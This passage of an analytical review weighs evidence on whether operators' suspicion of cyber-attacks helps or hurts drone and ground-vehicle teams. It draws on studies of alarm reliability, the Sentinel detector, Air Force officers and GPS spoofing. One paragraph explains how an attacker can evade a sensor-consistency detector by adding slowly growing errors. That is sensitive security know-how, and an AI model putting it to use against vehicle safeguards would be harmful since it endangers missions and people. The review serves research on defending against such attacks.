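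*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) reports a related experiment that used eye tracking to see where people's attention went. The researchers divided 39 student pilots into four groups. One had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, and two had alarms that the researchers described as 60 per cent reliable. Over ten system failures, one of these alarms gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the other missed three failures and gave one false alarm. The researchers told the pilots in these two groups that their alarm was imperfect and which error it tended to make.

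| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of looking time spent on the gauges when not busy | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Delay before first looking at the gauges when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Failures detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to respond to a failure when busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |

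Pilots whose alarm missed failures looked at the gauges even more than pilots who had no alarm, but this did not improve detection. When the pilots weren't busy, every group caught every failure. When they were busy inspecting targets, which is when they most needed help, the group with the miss-prone alarm caught 58 per cent of failures and the group without an alarm caught 92 per cent. The pilots with the miss-prone alarm did worse because they still depended on it to some extent.

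Pilots who had learned to expect false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges when an alert sounded while they were busy, compared with about 4 seconds in the other two groups with alarms. Wickens and colleagues estimate that these pilots then spent another 7.5 seconds making sure the failure was real. That estimate is shaky because it comes from subtracting one average from another. In the group without an alarm, the average response came before the average first look, so the two averages probably don't cover the same failures. The delay before the first look doesn't depend on this subtraction and is better evidence. If operators treated a Sentinel's alerts the same way, an attacker would gain many seconds.

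The false-alarm group also spent about twice as much of their looking time on the gauges as the perfect-alarm group, even though their own alarm rarely missed a failure. Wickens and colleagues suggest that false alarms caused general distrust, which may have made pilots suspect the system needed more monitoring. This is suspicion in the everyday sense. The paper has no measure of suspicion, and the pilots had no reason to think anyone was causing the false alarms.

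If false alarms also make people check when the alarm is silent, then compliance and reliance are not independent. The earlier evidence for this was weak, with only about ten pilots in each group. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, designed a more sensitive test, though it did not involve a drone. Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that was difficult to read. Each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge went out of its safe range in 40 of them. One alarm caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, while another gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures.

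False alarms harmed both kinds of dependence. Students in the false-alarm group took 1.69 seconds to respond to a genuine alert, compared with 0.37 seconds in the miss group. They also tracked the target less accurately before any alert had sounded, which suggests that they were already looking at the gauge. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 in the groups with a perfect alarm or no alarm and 182 in the miss group, though the difference from the miss group could be due to chance.

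Dixon and colleagues take the extra looking as a sign of reduced reliance. They think it unlikely that the students were preparing for the next alert, because the students responded slowly. The design makes preparation more plausible than the researchers allow. The false-alarm group got an alert in 72 of 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, so it made sense to look at the gauge early, even for someone who fully believed that silence meant all was well. The researchers found the same pattern when they analysed only the silent trials, but students could not know in advance which trials those would be. An operator whose Sentinel gave an alert once a week would have no such reason to prepare.

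The two groups also differed in how well they caught the alarm's mistakes. Alerts in the false-alarm group were genuine 56 per cent of the time (40 out of 72), and silence in the miss group was correct equally often, so students had the same reason to doubt each. Yet they wrongly accepted 35 per cent of false alarms and only 5 per cent of missed failures. Time pressure may be one reason. Someone who doubts a silent alarm can keep watching the gauge until the trial ends, but someone who hears an alert has to respond quickly and, in this experiment, couldn't take the response back. If so, operators may check least carefully when an alert requires an immediate decision, such as whether to bring a drone home.

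*Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) examines how an aid's tendency towards one kind of error affects trust and dependence when people try to keep simulated drones from colliding. People may depend on a machine less because they trust it less, or simply because they know which mistakes it makes, so it matters to study trust and dependence together.

The Illinois experiments probably overstate how much checking would help during an attack. Their gauges were always accurate, so anyone who looked carefully could tell whether the alarm was right. If an attacker has falsified a drone's readings, an operator who doubts the Sentinel and checks the raw data may see normal readings and wrongly conclude that the alert was false.

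### Accepting the machine's decisions

Operators must also decide whether to act on a machine's judgment, such as its identification of a target. Calhoun and colleagues list an Air Force experiment on how automation reliability and a second task affect trust and reliance. Its researchers expected people doing two tasks at once to rely too much on an unreliable aid.

In that experiment, 48 participants watched video from a simulated ground vehicle and looked for insurgents. An automated aid marked people on a map as insurgents or non-insurgents, and participants accepted or rejected each classification. The aid was right 93, 75 or 55 per cent of the time, depending on the group. Participants did the task once by itself and once while also responding to radio commands.

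With the least reliable aid, participants accepted an average of 7.4 of its classifications when they only had to search, and 8.5 when they also had to listen to the radio. Their trust ratings did not change with the second task, so a trust questionnaire would have missed the change in delegation.

The researchers interpreted the increase as a sign that busy people had less attention left for evaluating the aid. That may be right, but the score counts all acceptances, whether or not the aid was correct. The least reliable aid made seven errors and was right 55 per cent of the time, which implies about 16 classifications, nine of them correct. A participant who judged every case perfectly would have accepted nine, so an average of 8.5 is closer to the ideal than 7.4. Search performance did not differ significantly between conditions. The busy participants may have checked less, or may have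 rejected fewer correct classifications.

People also judged their aid's reliability only roughly. They estimated 84 per cent for the aid that was right 93 per cent of the time, 64 per cent for the one that was right 75 per cent, and 60 per cent for the one that was right 55 per cent. Their ratings of trust in the two weaker aids did not differ significantly. An attack that reduced an aid's accuracy from 75 to 55 per cent might therefore do little to reduce operators' trust.

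This experiment measured trust and reliance but did not manipulate state suspicion, as Calhoun and colleagues confirm. A follow-up on false alarms and misses, with more than 120 participants, did not manipulate it either, but did include the Suspicion Propensity Index. Scores on the index could show whether people more prone to suspicion accept fewer of an aid's judgments. Calhoun and colleagues give the follow-up's design and the prediction that false alarms would lower trust and reliance more than misses, but not the results.

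Counting acceptances and rejections also hides checking, the behaviour that suspicion is most likely to cause. A suspicious participant might check the video, find that the aid was right and press Accept. A trusting participant who pressed Accept without looking would leave the same record. To tell them apart, researchers need to know where people looked or how long they took.

*The effects of system reliability and task uncertainty* (2015) reports a drone experiment in which participants processed images of targets while handling three secondary tasks. The system's reliability and the uncertainty of the targets both affected how long people took over each image, but neither significantly affected accuracy. If people were slower with a less reliable system, as seems likely, the extra time could have been wasted, or it could have kept their accuracy from falling. Forcing some participants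 to answer quickly would help to separate these explanations. The abstract gives no measure of trust or suspicion.

Fighter pilots may soon make such decisions about uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside them. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) study how the accuracy of a display's recommendations affects pilots' trust when they control these aircraft on complex missions. A pilot who is also flying a fighter has less time to verify a recommendation than an operator at a ground station, and may have to accept or reject it on past experience alone.

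### Does doubt about one vehicle spread to the others?

In the checking example, an operator who suspected one drone out of four spent half their time on checks, while an operator who suspected all four had no time left. The time spent checking therefore depends heavily on whether doubt about one drone spreads to the others. Researchers call it the pull-down effect when one unreliable component lowers people's trust in the whole system.

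*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment by Lyons and colleagues. Earlier research had been done only in laboratories, and they wanted to know whether the effect would appear with real operators and a realistic task. Thirteen experienced fighter pilots flew six scenarios in a cockpit simulator, with four drones in each. They watched the drones for errors, reported unusual behaviour and chose one drone to strike a ground target. Four of the six scenarios included an unreliable drone.

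An unreliable drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the others. The pilots reported a higher workload for unreliable drones than for reliable ones, and a lower workload for drones they trusted more. Lyons and colleagues also gave some of the drones different names and suggested that their capabilities differed, to see whether this would help pilots judge each one separately, but it made no significant difference.

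With only 13 pilots, the experiment could have missed a moderate pull-down effect, and Lyons warns against relying on a single small study. The pilots' experience may have helped them judge each drone separately, but the experiment had no novice group for comparison. Watching for errors was also part of their job. An operator who noticed one drone misbehaving while busy with something else might be more likely to distrust the others as well.

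The finding is about trust and may not carry over to suspicion. A faulty sensor on one drone is little reason to doubt the next, so the pilots were right to judge each drone separately. An attack is more likely to affect several drones at once. False satellite signals can affect every drone in an area, and malicious code in a software update can reach the whole fleet. An operator who sees one drone go astray under those conditions should at least check the others, but an operator who has learned from ordinary faults to treat each drone separately may check them too late.

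How far an operator's suspicion of one vehicle should extend to the others depends on what they share. If four drones use the same satellite signals but only one has a new camera, a mismatch between map and camera on that drone could come from the signals or the camera. Comparing another drone's camera with its map would help identify the cause without frequent checks on all four. A second mismatch would point to the signals, while a good match would make the new camera the more likely cause.

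Doubt can also spread from one operator to another. *Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* (2025) studies how trust in autonomous systems spreads between operators, and compares friends with strangers. An operator may take a friend's warning more seriously than a stranger's, although the friend may be no better at recognising an attack. The next operator has something to check if a colleague reports exactly what looked wrong, such as a road junction missing from the picture, rather than just saying "I don't trust that drone".

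## The case that suspicion makes the team perform worse

The argument that suspicion harms the team starts with the time an operator takes from the mission to find out whether someone has tampered with a vehicle. Suspicion also takes attention away from other vehicles, and it can lead an operator to overrule an automated aid that is right more often than the operator is. The main evidence is an experiment by Gay and colleagues in which Air Force officers supervising a ground vehicle performed worse the more suspicious they were.

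### What a delay costs

A ground vehicle moving at 5 metres per second covers 300 metres in a minute, and a drone flying at 25 metres per second covers 1.5 kilometres. If an attacker has changed the route, either one travels that far towards the wrong place for each minute the operator spends comparing the camera feed with the map.

A delay can also hurt the mission when nothing is wrong with the vehicle. In 2018 slides, SERC describes a drone experiment that the University of Virginia team was planning, in which a pilot searches enemy territory for wounded troops so that medical help can reach them. Each drone can fly for up to an hour. A pilot who spent six minutes investigating an attack that never happened would use a tenth of that time, and the wounded would wait six minutes longer.

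When an attack occurs in this scenario, malicious software alters the drone's waypoints and may also falsify the pilot's display to hide the change. The Sentinel detects the inconsistency, responds automatically, then offers the pilot further options, such as reloading the flight plan, steering by hand, landing the drone or calling in another. For some options it predicts how long recovery will take and how much of the system will work afterwards, each with a margin of error. The pilot can then test the chosen fix before relying on it, a step SERC describes as optional but useful for dispelling doubt. A pilot without doubts would skip the test and get the drone back to work sooner, losing nothing if the fix had worked.

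Suspicion also takes time away from the operator's other work. An operator who is closely checking several vehicles may have no time left to look for targets.

Stutts (2020), in *Human Performance in Cyber-Vulnerable Highly Automated Unmanned Aerial Systems*, compared aviators, video gamers and non-gamers as they controlled several drones. The non-gamers did worst, but all three groups took significantly longer to respond to cyber events. Task load also affected how accurately they responded. The abstract mentions no measure of suspicion, and operators may have been slower because an attack is harder to recognise than an ordinary fault.

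### Overruling a better aid

A Sentinel can use information that the operator never sees. It looks for behaviour that the vehicle's commands don't explain. Beling, Horowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Security Engineering*, give the example of a waypoint that changes without the drone receiving a message to change it. An operator looking at the map might see only a drone following its route.

Horowitz, Beling and colleagues (2015) report in *Security Engineering Project* that in a week of flight tests in Georgia in October 2014, the Sentinel's protections worked against simulated attacks on a small research drone's satellite navigation, waypoints, camera mount and video system. The developers designed these attacks themselves, and an enemy's might be harder to detect.

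If the Sentinel is better than the operator, the operator has to be selective about overruling it. Suppose the Sentinel judges 95 out of 100 periods of operation correctly, and a suspicious operator overrules it in 20 of the 100, including four of the five it got wrong. The operator corrects four mistakes but reverses 16 correct judgments, so the team gets 83 periods right, when the Sentinel alone would have got 95.

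More generally, let *a* be the share of periods the aid judges correctly, *r* the share in which the operator overrules it, and *w* the share of overruled judgments that were wrong. When the only question is whether there is an attack, the team is right in a share *a* + *r*(2*w* − 1) of periods, so overruling improves accuracy only if *w* is above one half. An operator who overruled this Sentinel at random would have a *w* of .05. To improve the team's accuracy, an operator would need a *w* more than ten times as high.

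This calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, which they rarely are. If the four mistakes the operator corrected were missed attacks and the 16 new ones were needless interventions, the operator still reduces total harm when a missed attack is more than four times as harmful as a needless intervention. Losing a drone could easily be worse than that. The argument that suspicion hurts performance is strongest for operators whose doubts poorly match the system's actual mistakes, or for missions where interruption is itself dangerous.

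Operators may also doubt the Sentinel itself. Beling and colleagues report on work with drone operators at Creech Air Force Base who received information from a Sentinel during cyber-attacks. The operators preferred to keep a human in the decision process but were unsure how to respond. They asked how they would know that the Sentinel was not under attack, wondered about aircraft in the hangar being readied for later missions, and wanted to know whether they could reach a cyber expert when needed.

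An operator may reasonably question whether the Sentinel can be trusted, but has little means of finding out during a mission. In the planned drone experiment, the Sentinel runs on a separate computer from the ground control system, which should make it harder to attack both at once, but the operator still has to take that separation on trust. An operator who remains unsure may ignore a working Sentinel when it is most useful.

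### Evidence that people leave good aids unused

Soldiers sometimes avoid automation they have been given. Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, assessed crews who worked with a crewed vehicle and an armed uncrewed one during live-fire gunnery and training exercises at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. The crews did many tasks manually, were slow to use the technology, and had low to moderate trust in it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that its newness was one reason.

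This is evidence about trust. It doesn't show whether the crews were suspicious, or whether working manually made them perform worse. Disuse harms a team only if the automation would have done better than the people who chose not to use it, and new automation may not.

People also check an aid more when the stakes are high. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, varied how risky a situation seemed and whether an alarm system tended towards false alarms or misses. In the high-risk condition, people using the system prone to false alarms re-checked more often, both after an alarm and when there was none. If operators behave the same way, they will spend the most time checking during missions where delay may do the most harm. But an error-prone alarm is not clearly a good aid, and high risk is a sensible reason to check one.

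An operator can also step in when a vehicle needs no help. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* reports an experiment with an interface for people who remotely monitor automated vehicles. The interface showed how likely a vehicle was to need intervention, with a timer that ran while the vehicle was stationary and a visual alert ten seconds after it stopped. The alert reduced unnecessary interventions. Some unnecessary interventions may therefore come from a lack of information about what the vehicle is doing, which can affect even an operator who isn't suspicious of it.

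None of these studies separates suspicion from low trust or ordinary caution. They make it plausible that suspicion leads to disuse, but the claim that suspicion lowers performance depends mainly on the ground vehicle experiment.

### The ground vehicle experiment

The experiment grew out of the work at Creech. According to Beling and colleagues, the researchers wanted to know how suspicion affects the performance of the human–machine team, and whether the possible consequences of a decision change that effect. They were also considering whether the Air Force should prefer more or less suspicious operators, and whether a Sentinel should act by itself or leave the decision to a person. If suspicion harms performance, that is a reason to choose less suspicious operators and to give the Sentinel more freedom.

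The participants were 32 Air Force officers. Beling and colleagues, whose slides evidently describe the same experiment, place it at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. The eight scenarios involved a remotely controlled truck and ranged from a training mission in the United States to a conflict in the Middle East. Some included a cyber-attack. The Sentinel missed some of the attacks and gave some false alarms.

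The researchers measured perceived uncertainty, perceived malicious intent, suspicion, workload and how serious the consequences seemed. Beling and colleagues do not list cognitive activity, the third part of state suspicion, among the measures. If the researchers did not measure it, some of what they recorded as suspicion might be distrust.

The researchers judged performance by how desirable the officer's response was and how long it took. Scoring desirability requires ranking the possible responses in each scenario, which means deciding how much to value caution. An officer who stops the truck as a precaution could score well if safety ranks above the mission and badly if it ranks below. The abstract of the 2019 article does not explain how the researchers ranked the responses.

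Gay and colleagues report a significant negative relationship between suspicion and team performance. The abstract gives results for some of the scenario types.

| Scenario type | Suspicion | Officers' responses |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, with an alert | Rose | No figures given |
| Attack, no alert (missed attack) | Rose, and officers looked for more information | Slower and highly varied; 17.2% less desirable, 21.9% over-reliant |
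| No attack, with an alert (false alarm) | Did not rise because of the alert alone | 95.3% highly desirable |
| No attack, no alert | No result given | No figures given |

The percentages match 11, 14 and 61 responses out of 64, the total for each type of error if all 32 officers went through two missed attacks and two false alarms. The abstract does not give this total, so it is an inference. If it is right, and no response counted as both less desirable and over-reliant, 25 of the 64 responses to missed attacks fell short, compared with three of the 64 to false alarms.

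This large difference fits the argument that suspicion is harmful. During missed attacks, officers became more suspicious, took longer and often chose badly. During false alarms, the alert alone did not make them suspicious, and they nearly always chose well. However, a missed attack is also a harder problem than a false alarm, which could explain both the suspicion and the poor responses.

The missing figures for correct alerts are important because they could help show whether suspicion itself lowers performance. An attack and an alert together raised suspicion, so if suspicion does lower performance, officers should have done relatively badly in those scenarios. If they did well, their poor performance when attacks were missed probably came from the lack of an alert.

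The strength of the overall relationship is also hard to judge, because the abstract reports that it is significant without giving its size. A simple correlation would have to reach about .35 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level if the analysis used one average score for each of 32 officers, but only about .12 if it treated 256 separate responses as if they came from different people. Suspicion would account for at least 12 per cent of the variation in performance in the first case, but possibly as little as 1.5 per cent in the second. A result at the lower end would be a weak basis for selecting operators.

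In an earlier version of the findings, *Operator Suspicion and Decision Responses to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Ground Vehicle* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2017), suspicion correlated negatively with a score for the quality of the response. This suggests that suspicious officers gave worse responses as well as slower ones. The abstract doesn't state whether the correlation was significant.

Beling and colleagues had already reported in 2016, among their early findings, that performance fell as suspicion rose, with "more false alarms, more missed detections". The researchers decided in advance when the Sentinel would make mistakes, so these errors were presumably the whole team's, such as treating a healthy truck as hacked. In the false-alarm scenarios, at most 4.7 per cent of officers' responses were not highly desirable, so any sizeable increase in that mistake must have come from scenarios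 with neither an attack nor an alert.

### Alerts and the search for information

An alert alone did not make officers suspicious in any of the three versions of the study, but Gay and colleagues say it prompts a wider search for information, which could then lead to suspicion. An officer who receives an alert might check the camera, the map and the truck's movements. If there is an attack, the officer finds something odd and becomes suspicious, but otherwise everything matches and the officer carries on.

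This result makes it harder to argue that suspicion is harmful. Suspicion should do the most harm when there is no attack, because the time spent on it then brings only reassurance. But the false alarms seem to have produced little suspicion, so the good responses to them mostly show how unsuspicious officers handle a false alarm. A suspicious officer might have responded differently, for example by abandoning the mission or questioning the truck's instruments for the next ten minutes.

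The officers also had little chance to tire of false alarms, since each probably encountered only two. The student pilots in the Illinois experiments, who had learned to expect false alarms, were slow to check their gauges when an alert sounded while they were busy. Operators might respond much worse to a Sentinel that gave false alarms every week than to the one in the ground vehicle experiment.

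### Were suspicious officers slower?

The argument about delay depends on suspicious officers having taken longer to respond, and accounts of the experiment conflict on whether they did. Beling and colleagues state that response time increased with suspicion, and the 2019 article reports that officers were both more suspicious and slower in the missed-attack scenarios. But in the dissertation, Gay and colleagues report a significant negative correlation between suspicion and response time, which would normally mean that more suspicious officers responded faster.

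The dissertation's abstract also reports a "direct relationship" between response time and team performance, which normally means the two rise together. If the researchers recorded time in seconds, suspicious officers responded faster and faster officers did worse, so suspicion might have harmed performance by making people act hastily. If they instead used a score that gave more points for quicker responses, suspicious officers responded more slowly, and slower officers did worse.

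Both interpretations fit a negative link between suspicion and performance, but officers who act too quickly need to check more before they decide, while those who take too long need to stop checking sooner. The 2017 abstract reports a strong correlation between performance and response time but doesn't give its direction, so it does not show which interpretation is right.

The accounts could also both be right if they compare different things. Suppose one officer rates her suspicion at 2 in an easy scenario and responds in 40 seconds, then rates it at 4 in a hard one and takes 70 seconds. A colleague rates his suspicion at 4 and 6 in the same scenarios, and takes 30 and 60 seconds. Both are slower when they are more suspicious, but the colleague is on average more suspicious (5 compared with 3) and faster (45 seconds compared with 55). Comparing scenarios would therefore link suspicion to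 slower responses, while comparing officers would link it to faster ones.

The slides and the 2019 article make it more likely that suspicion was associated with slower responses, at least in some scenarios. The abstracts do not explain the dissertation's result, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

Even if officers were slower during missed attacks, suspicion may not be the cause. An officer knows at once to respond when a Sentinel gives an alert, but has to notice the problem first when it misses an attack. If the researchers timed responses from the start of the attack, the response times for missed attacks include the time before the officer suspected anything. A long response time could then mean that the officer was too slow to become suspicious.

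The meaning of the main finding also depends on how the researchers combined time with quality. According to the dissertation's abstract, it is "possible" that suspicion is related to team performance through time, and an enhanced performance measure might reveal this. The 2019 article then reports a significant relationship using both desirability and time. If the researchers merged them into a single score, suspicious officers could score lower because they took longer, even when they chose equally good responses. The delay would still matter on an urgent mission, but might not if there were time to spare.

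### Over-reliance among the failures

The most direct reply to the argument is that many of the failures look like the result of too little suspicion, so making those officers less suspicious would hardly have helped. The researchers classed 21.9 per cent of responses to missed attacks as over-reliance. If these responses did not overlap with the less desirable ones, they made up 14 of the 25 that fell short.

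The difference between 14 and 11 responses is too small to conclude that over-reliance was the more common failure. If the 64 responses were independent, the true rate of over-reliance could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 33 per cent. Each officer probably gave two responses, so the uncertainty is somewhat greater. Still, over-reliance was common enough that suspicion alone would not explain all the failures.

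Someone who thinks suspicion is harmful could answer that an officer can be both suspicious and over-reliant in the same scenario. He might notice the truck drifting, spend a minute looking for the cause, find nothing conclusive and decide that the Sentinel would have warned him. His suspicion would have used up a minute without improving his decision. This is possible, especially because officers in the missed-attack scenarios became more suspicious overall.

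Comparing the suspicion scores of the officers who over-relied with those of the officers who responded well to the same missed attack would help to show which explanation is right. If the over-reliant officers were less suspicious, suspicion probably helped when the team most needed its human member. If they were equally or more suspicious, suspicion did not protect them. The abstracts do not give separate scores for the two groups.

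### Slow because suspicious, or slow because untrained?

Operators may also respond slowly because nobody has taught them what to do. According to SERC, the Virginia team found earlier that operators without dedicated orientation cannot respond to a detected attack in time or reliably choose a good solution. SERC attributes this to their unfamiliarity with cyber-attacks and their consequences, with recovery technology, and with the possibility that the attacker will react to the recovery almost at once.

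An officer who lacks this knowledge is likely to feel uncertain, and the researchers measured uncertainty as part of suspicion. The officer would also respond slowly and sometimes badly. Poor preparation could therefore link suspicion to worse performance even if worrying about an attacker did no harm.

Alshammari (2019), in *Trust and Suspicion as a Function of Cyber Security*, also concludes that Air Force operators need training to detect and respond to attacks. He based this on a literature review, interview questions and an experiment. His thesis adviser, John Elshaw, co-wrote the ground vehicle article, so the two works are not entirely independent. The thesis abstract does not report a comparison between trained and untrained operators.

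One of SERC's hypotheses is that an operator with a Sentinel chooses better solutions than either would alone. If that is right, simply handing decisions to the machine is not the remedy for slow or poor ones. In the later drone experiment, pilots received an orientation on cyber-attacks, recovery and the Sentinel before they began. Because this was part of the procedure for the pilots in general, the experiment did not test how much it helped. Researchers could test that by training half the operators and giving all of them the same attacks. If the trained group responded faster and better while remaining just as suspicious, lack of knowledge would explain the delays better than suspicion.

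## The case that suspicion protects the mission

The view that suspicion protects the mission rests on attacks that trigger no alert, either because a Sentinel misses them or because the attacker deceives it along with the vehicle. Only the operator can then discover the attack, and an operator who believes the display has no reason to look for one. Defenders of this view can accept that doubt takes time, because a few minutes of checking matter little compared with a lost drone.

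### How an attacker can fool the detector too

Many automatic detectors work by comparing sensor readings. If the satellite receiver reports a sudden jump that the drone's motion sensors did not register, something is wrong. In *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, Elfar, Zhu and colleagues (2019) explain how an attacker who has compromised enough sensors can evade this kind of detector. The attacker adds small errors that grow slowly, so no single reading stands out, and the drone's controller steers it off course while trying to keep it on its route.

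Suppose a drone flies at 25 metres per second and false signals turn its course by 2 degrees. It will be about 50 metres off course after one minute and about 500 metres off after ten. A 30-degree turn would take it 750 metres off course in one minute, but a detector would be much more likely to catch it. During the slow drift, the map looks normal and only the camera picture shows a difference, which is slight at first.

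If the detector misses a share *q* of attacks and the operator catches a share *d* of those, the team misses *q*(1 − *d*). For example, if the detector misses 10 per cent of attacks and the operator catches half of those, the team misses 5 per cent. But *d* may be much lower than the operator's success rate with attacks in general, because an attack subtle enough to pass the detector is probably hard for a person to see as well. If the operator looks only at the same falsified readings as the detector, *d* is close to zero. The argument for suspicion therefore depends on the operator having some evidence that the attacker does not control, such as the camera picture.

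### The Duke University spoofing experiment

In *Human augmentation of UAV cyber-attack detection* (2018), Zhu, Elfar and colleagues at Duke University tested whether people could use the camera in this way. Thirty-six people aged 19 to 34 each supervised simulated drones in two 18-minute sessions, one with three drones and one with six. Their main task was to send the drones to targets and count the road intersections in the camera picture there. They also had to keep the drones out of hazard areas that appeared and disappeared at random, and decide whether any drone was being spoofed.

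A spoofed drone turned 30 to 60 degrees away from its course, and 10 to 20 seconds later a message warned the participant that someone might be attacking the drone. Each participant got 15 of these messages over the two sessions, but seven were false alarms about drones that were flying normally. The participant could compare the camera picture, which was always genuine, with the drone's position on the map, then either send the drone home or let it carry on.

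| | Judged correctly | Judged wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine attack (8 per participant) | 78% | 22% (treated as a false alarm) |
| False alarm (7 per participant) | 84% | 16% (treated as an attack) |

In 65 per cent of the sessions, participants judged more than 80 per cent of these events correctly. With only six or nine events per session, that meant at most one mistake. In about half of those 65 per cent, they made none. Their only preparation was a tutorial and a practice session.

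Zhu and colleagues also report that 17 per cent of participants lost at least one drone through wrong decisions. This figure is based on a count of 12, which is 17 per cent of the 72 sessions but a third of the 36 participants. Zhu and colleagues describe how often these 12 played video games, which suggests that they counted people rather than sessions. The share of participants who lost a drone was therefore probably a third, which is high for people who are supposed to be the last defence.

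As noted earlier, overruling an aid improves accuracy only when more than half of the overruled judgments were wrong. If every participant in this study judged every message, they dismissed about 275 of the 540 messages, and 77 per cent of those were false alarms. Doubting the warnings helped here, because participants judged 81 per cent of all messages correctly, whereas someone who believed every message would have been right 53 per cent of the time.

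Suspicion helped in the Duke study because the warnings were poor. If the same participants, with the same skill, had received 100 alerts from an aid whose alerts were right 95 per cent of the time, they would have dismissed about 25, of which only four would have been false alarms. The Duke result supports doubting a bad detector, which is a weaker claim than defenders of suspicion want to make.

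#### Landmarks and the main task

What participants looked at made some difference. Elfar and colleagues analysed 641 location checks by 36 participants, evidently from the same experiment.

| What participants compared | Share of checks | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Road patterns | 59.3% | 15.0% |
| Terrain, such as a coastline | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Buildings and other landmarks | 17.0% | 19.3% |

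Zhu and colleagues suggest that people may prefer unusual road patterns because they are easier to see than buildings and quicker to use than a coastline. But participants chose their own landmarks, so they may have used roads mostly where the comparison was easy anyway. The difference in errors is about 5 percentage points, too small to be the main reason some people did well.

The share of intersections that participants counted correctly was almost unrelated to the time they spent checking for spoofing (a correlation of .02) or to how many attacks they judged correctly (-.02). This seems to weaken the argument that suspicion takes attention away from the mission. But every session included spoofing messages, so there was no comparison with people who never had to check.

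Other results do point to competition for attention. Participants who spent more time counting intersections judged fewer attacks correctly (-.28). Drones also took much more damage from hazard areas when participants supervised six instead of three (average scores of 31.4 and 9.6, respectively), although the number of drones did not significantly affect either counting or spoofing decisions.

Participants who took longer over their spoofing checks were right less often (-.38). Zhu and colleagues infer that early detection is better. But the difficult cases may have taken longer and produced more mistakes, in which case hurrying would not have helped.

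The larger problem for the protective view is that a message accompanied every attack, so nobody had to discover one unaided. Each attack was also a turn of at least 30 degrees, which is much cruder than the slow drift that can escape a detector. The experiment is good evidence that people can check an alert against a camera, but it does not show that they would catch an attack the detector misses.

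### Attacks that come without an alert

A closer test of unreported attacks comes from crewed aircraft. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) put 30 student pilots in a simulated Cessna and falsified their navigation data on three flights without triggering an alarm. On the first flight, the false data pointed to the wrong airport. On the second, the data pointed to the wrong one of two parallel runways during an approach in bad weather. On the third, the displayed speed dropped to zero after take-off.

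All the pilots appeared to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. They took an average of 46.7 seconds to respond to the anomaly, and those who responded quickly did not always diagnose it correctly. Some blamed the false speed on a broken airspeed indicator and began the wrong procedure, although other instruments showed the correct information.

These pilots had reason to be uncertain and were trying to work out what was wrong, but they began with ordinary doubt about the instruments, not suspicion. Defenders of suspicion can argue that the missing part, perceived malintent, would have helped. A pilot who thinks one instrument has failed may turn to another display that uses the same satellite signals, while one who suspects spoofing has a reason to disregard everything derived from those signals and use the engine gauges, the compass or the view outside.

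The experiment makes this plausible but does not test it, because Durieux and colleagues measured confidence in GPS, not suspicion. The confidence ratings also complicate the idea that trusting less is safer. More experienced pilots tended to report more confidence in GPS, though this difference fell just short of significance at the 5 per cent level. Yet they handled the spoofing better and were more likely to radio for help when unsure. Pilots who rated their awareness of GPS risks more highly were also more confident in GPS (a correlation of .71).

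Beginners and intermediate pilots more often kept relying on GPS when the instruments disagreed, even though they did not report significantly higher confidence in it. This is some evidence that they overtrusted a compromised system. But the evidence depends on one researcher's yes-or-no judgments of each pilot's behaviour, which Durieux and colleagues treat as exploratory.

Response times fell from 52 seconds for beginners to 42 seconds for the most advanced pilots. The paper calls the effect of experience highly significant, but the threshold it gives for the test (F = 7.71) does not fit a comparison of 30 pilots in three groups. The difference in how well pilots managed the flights is better evidence that experience helps than the ten-second gap.

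The simulator also made detection easier in one respect, because the researchers could not falsify its moving map. On the first flight, a pilot who compared the two screens could see the aircraft leaving its route, which the operator of a spoofed drone could not do.

### When a teammate gives false information

An attacker might take over an automated crew member instead of a sensor. Researchers at Arizona State University studied drone crews in which two people exchange text messages with a "synthetic" pilot, a computer agent that flies the drone. *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, by Demir, McNeese and colleagues, reports on 22 of these crews. The pilot was actually a trained experimenter in another room who used a restricted vocabulary to pass as a machine.

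Each crew flew ten 40-minute missions to photograph ground targets. The navigator told the pilot the route and its speed and altitude limits. The photographer and pilot agreed on the speed and altitude needed for a good picture, and the photographer then reported whether the picture was good. Each crew member depended on the others' messages, so false information from the pilot could mislead the whole crew.

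The researchers introduced three kinds of problems. In an automation failure, part of a crew member's display malfunctioned. In an autonomy failure, the pilot gave the others wrong information or took the wrong action. In a simulated cyber-attack during the final mission, a hijacked pilot sent the crew false information about where the drone was going.

Crews coped better with automation failures than with autonomy failures. Demir and colleagues measured how long they took to work out a new way of proceeding and then to put it into practice, as well as how quickly they got a good photograph. They suggest three explanations for the difference:

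- automation failures were more obvious
- the pilot's odd behaviour took longer to recognise as a failure
- people trusted the pilot too much and themselves too little, and so let the failure continue

Only the last of these is about overtrust, and the comparison cannot separate it from the others. Even someone who trusts a display completely can easily notice that it is blank. A pilot flying to the wrong waypoint might be following an instruction the photographer has not seen, so even a wary photographer could need time to recognise the mistake.

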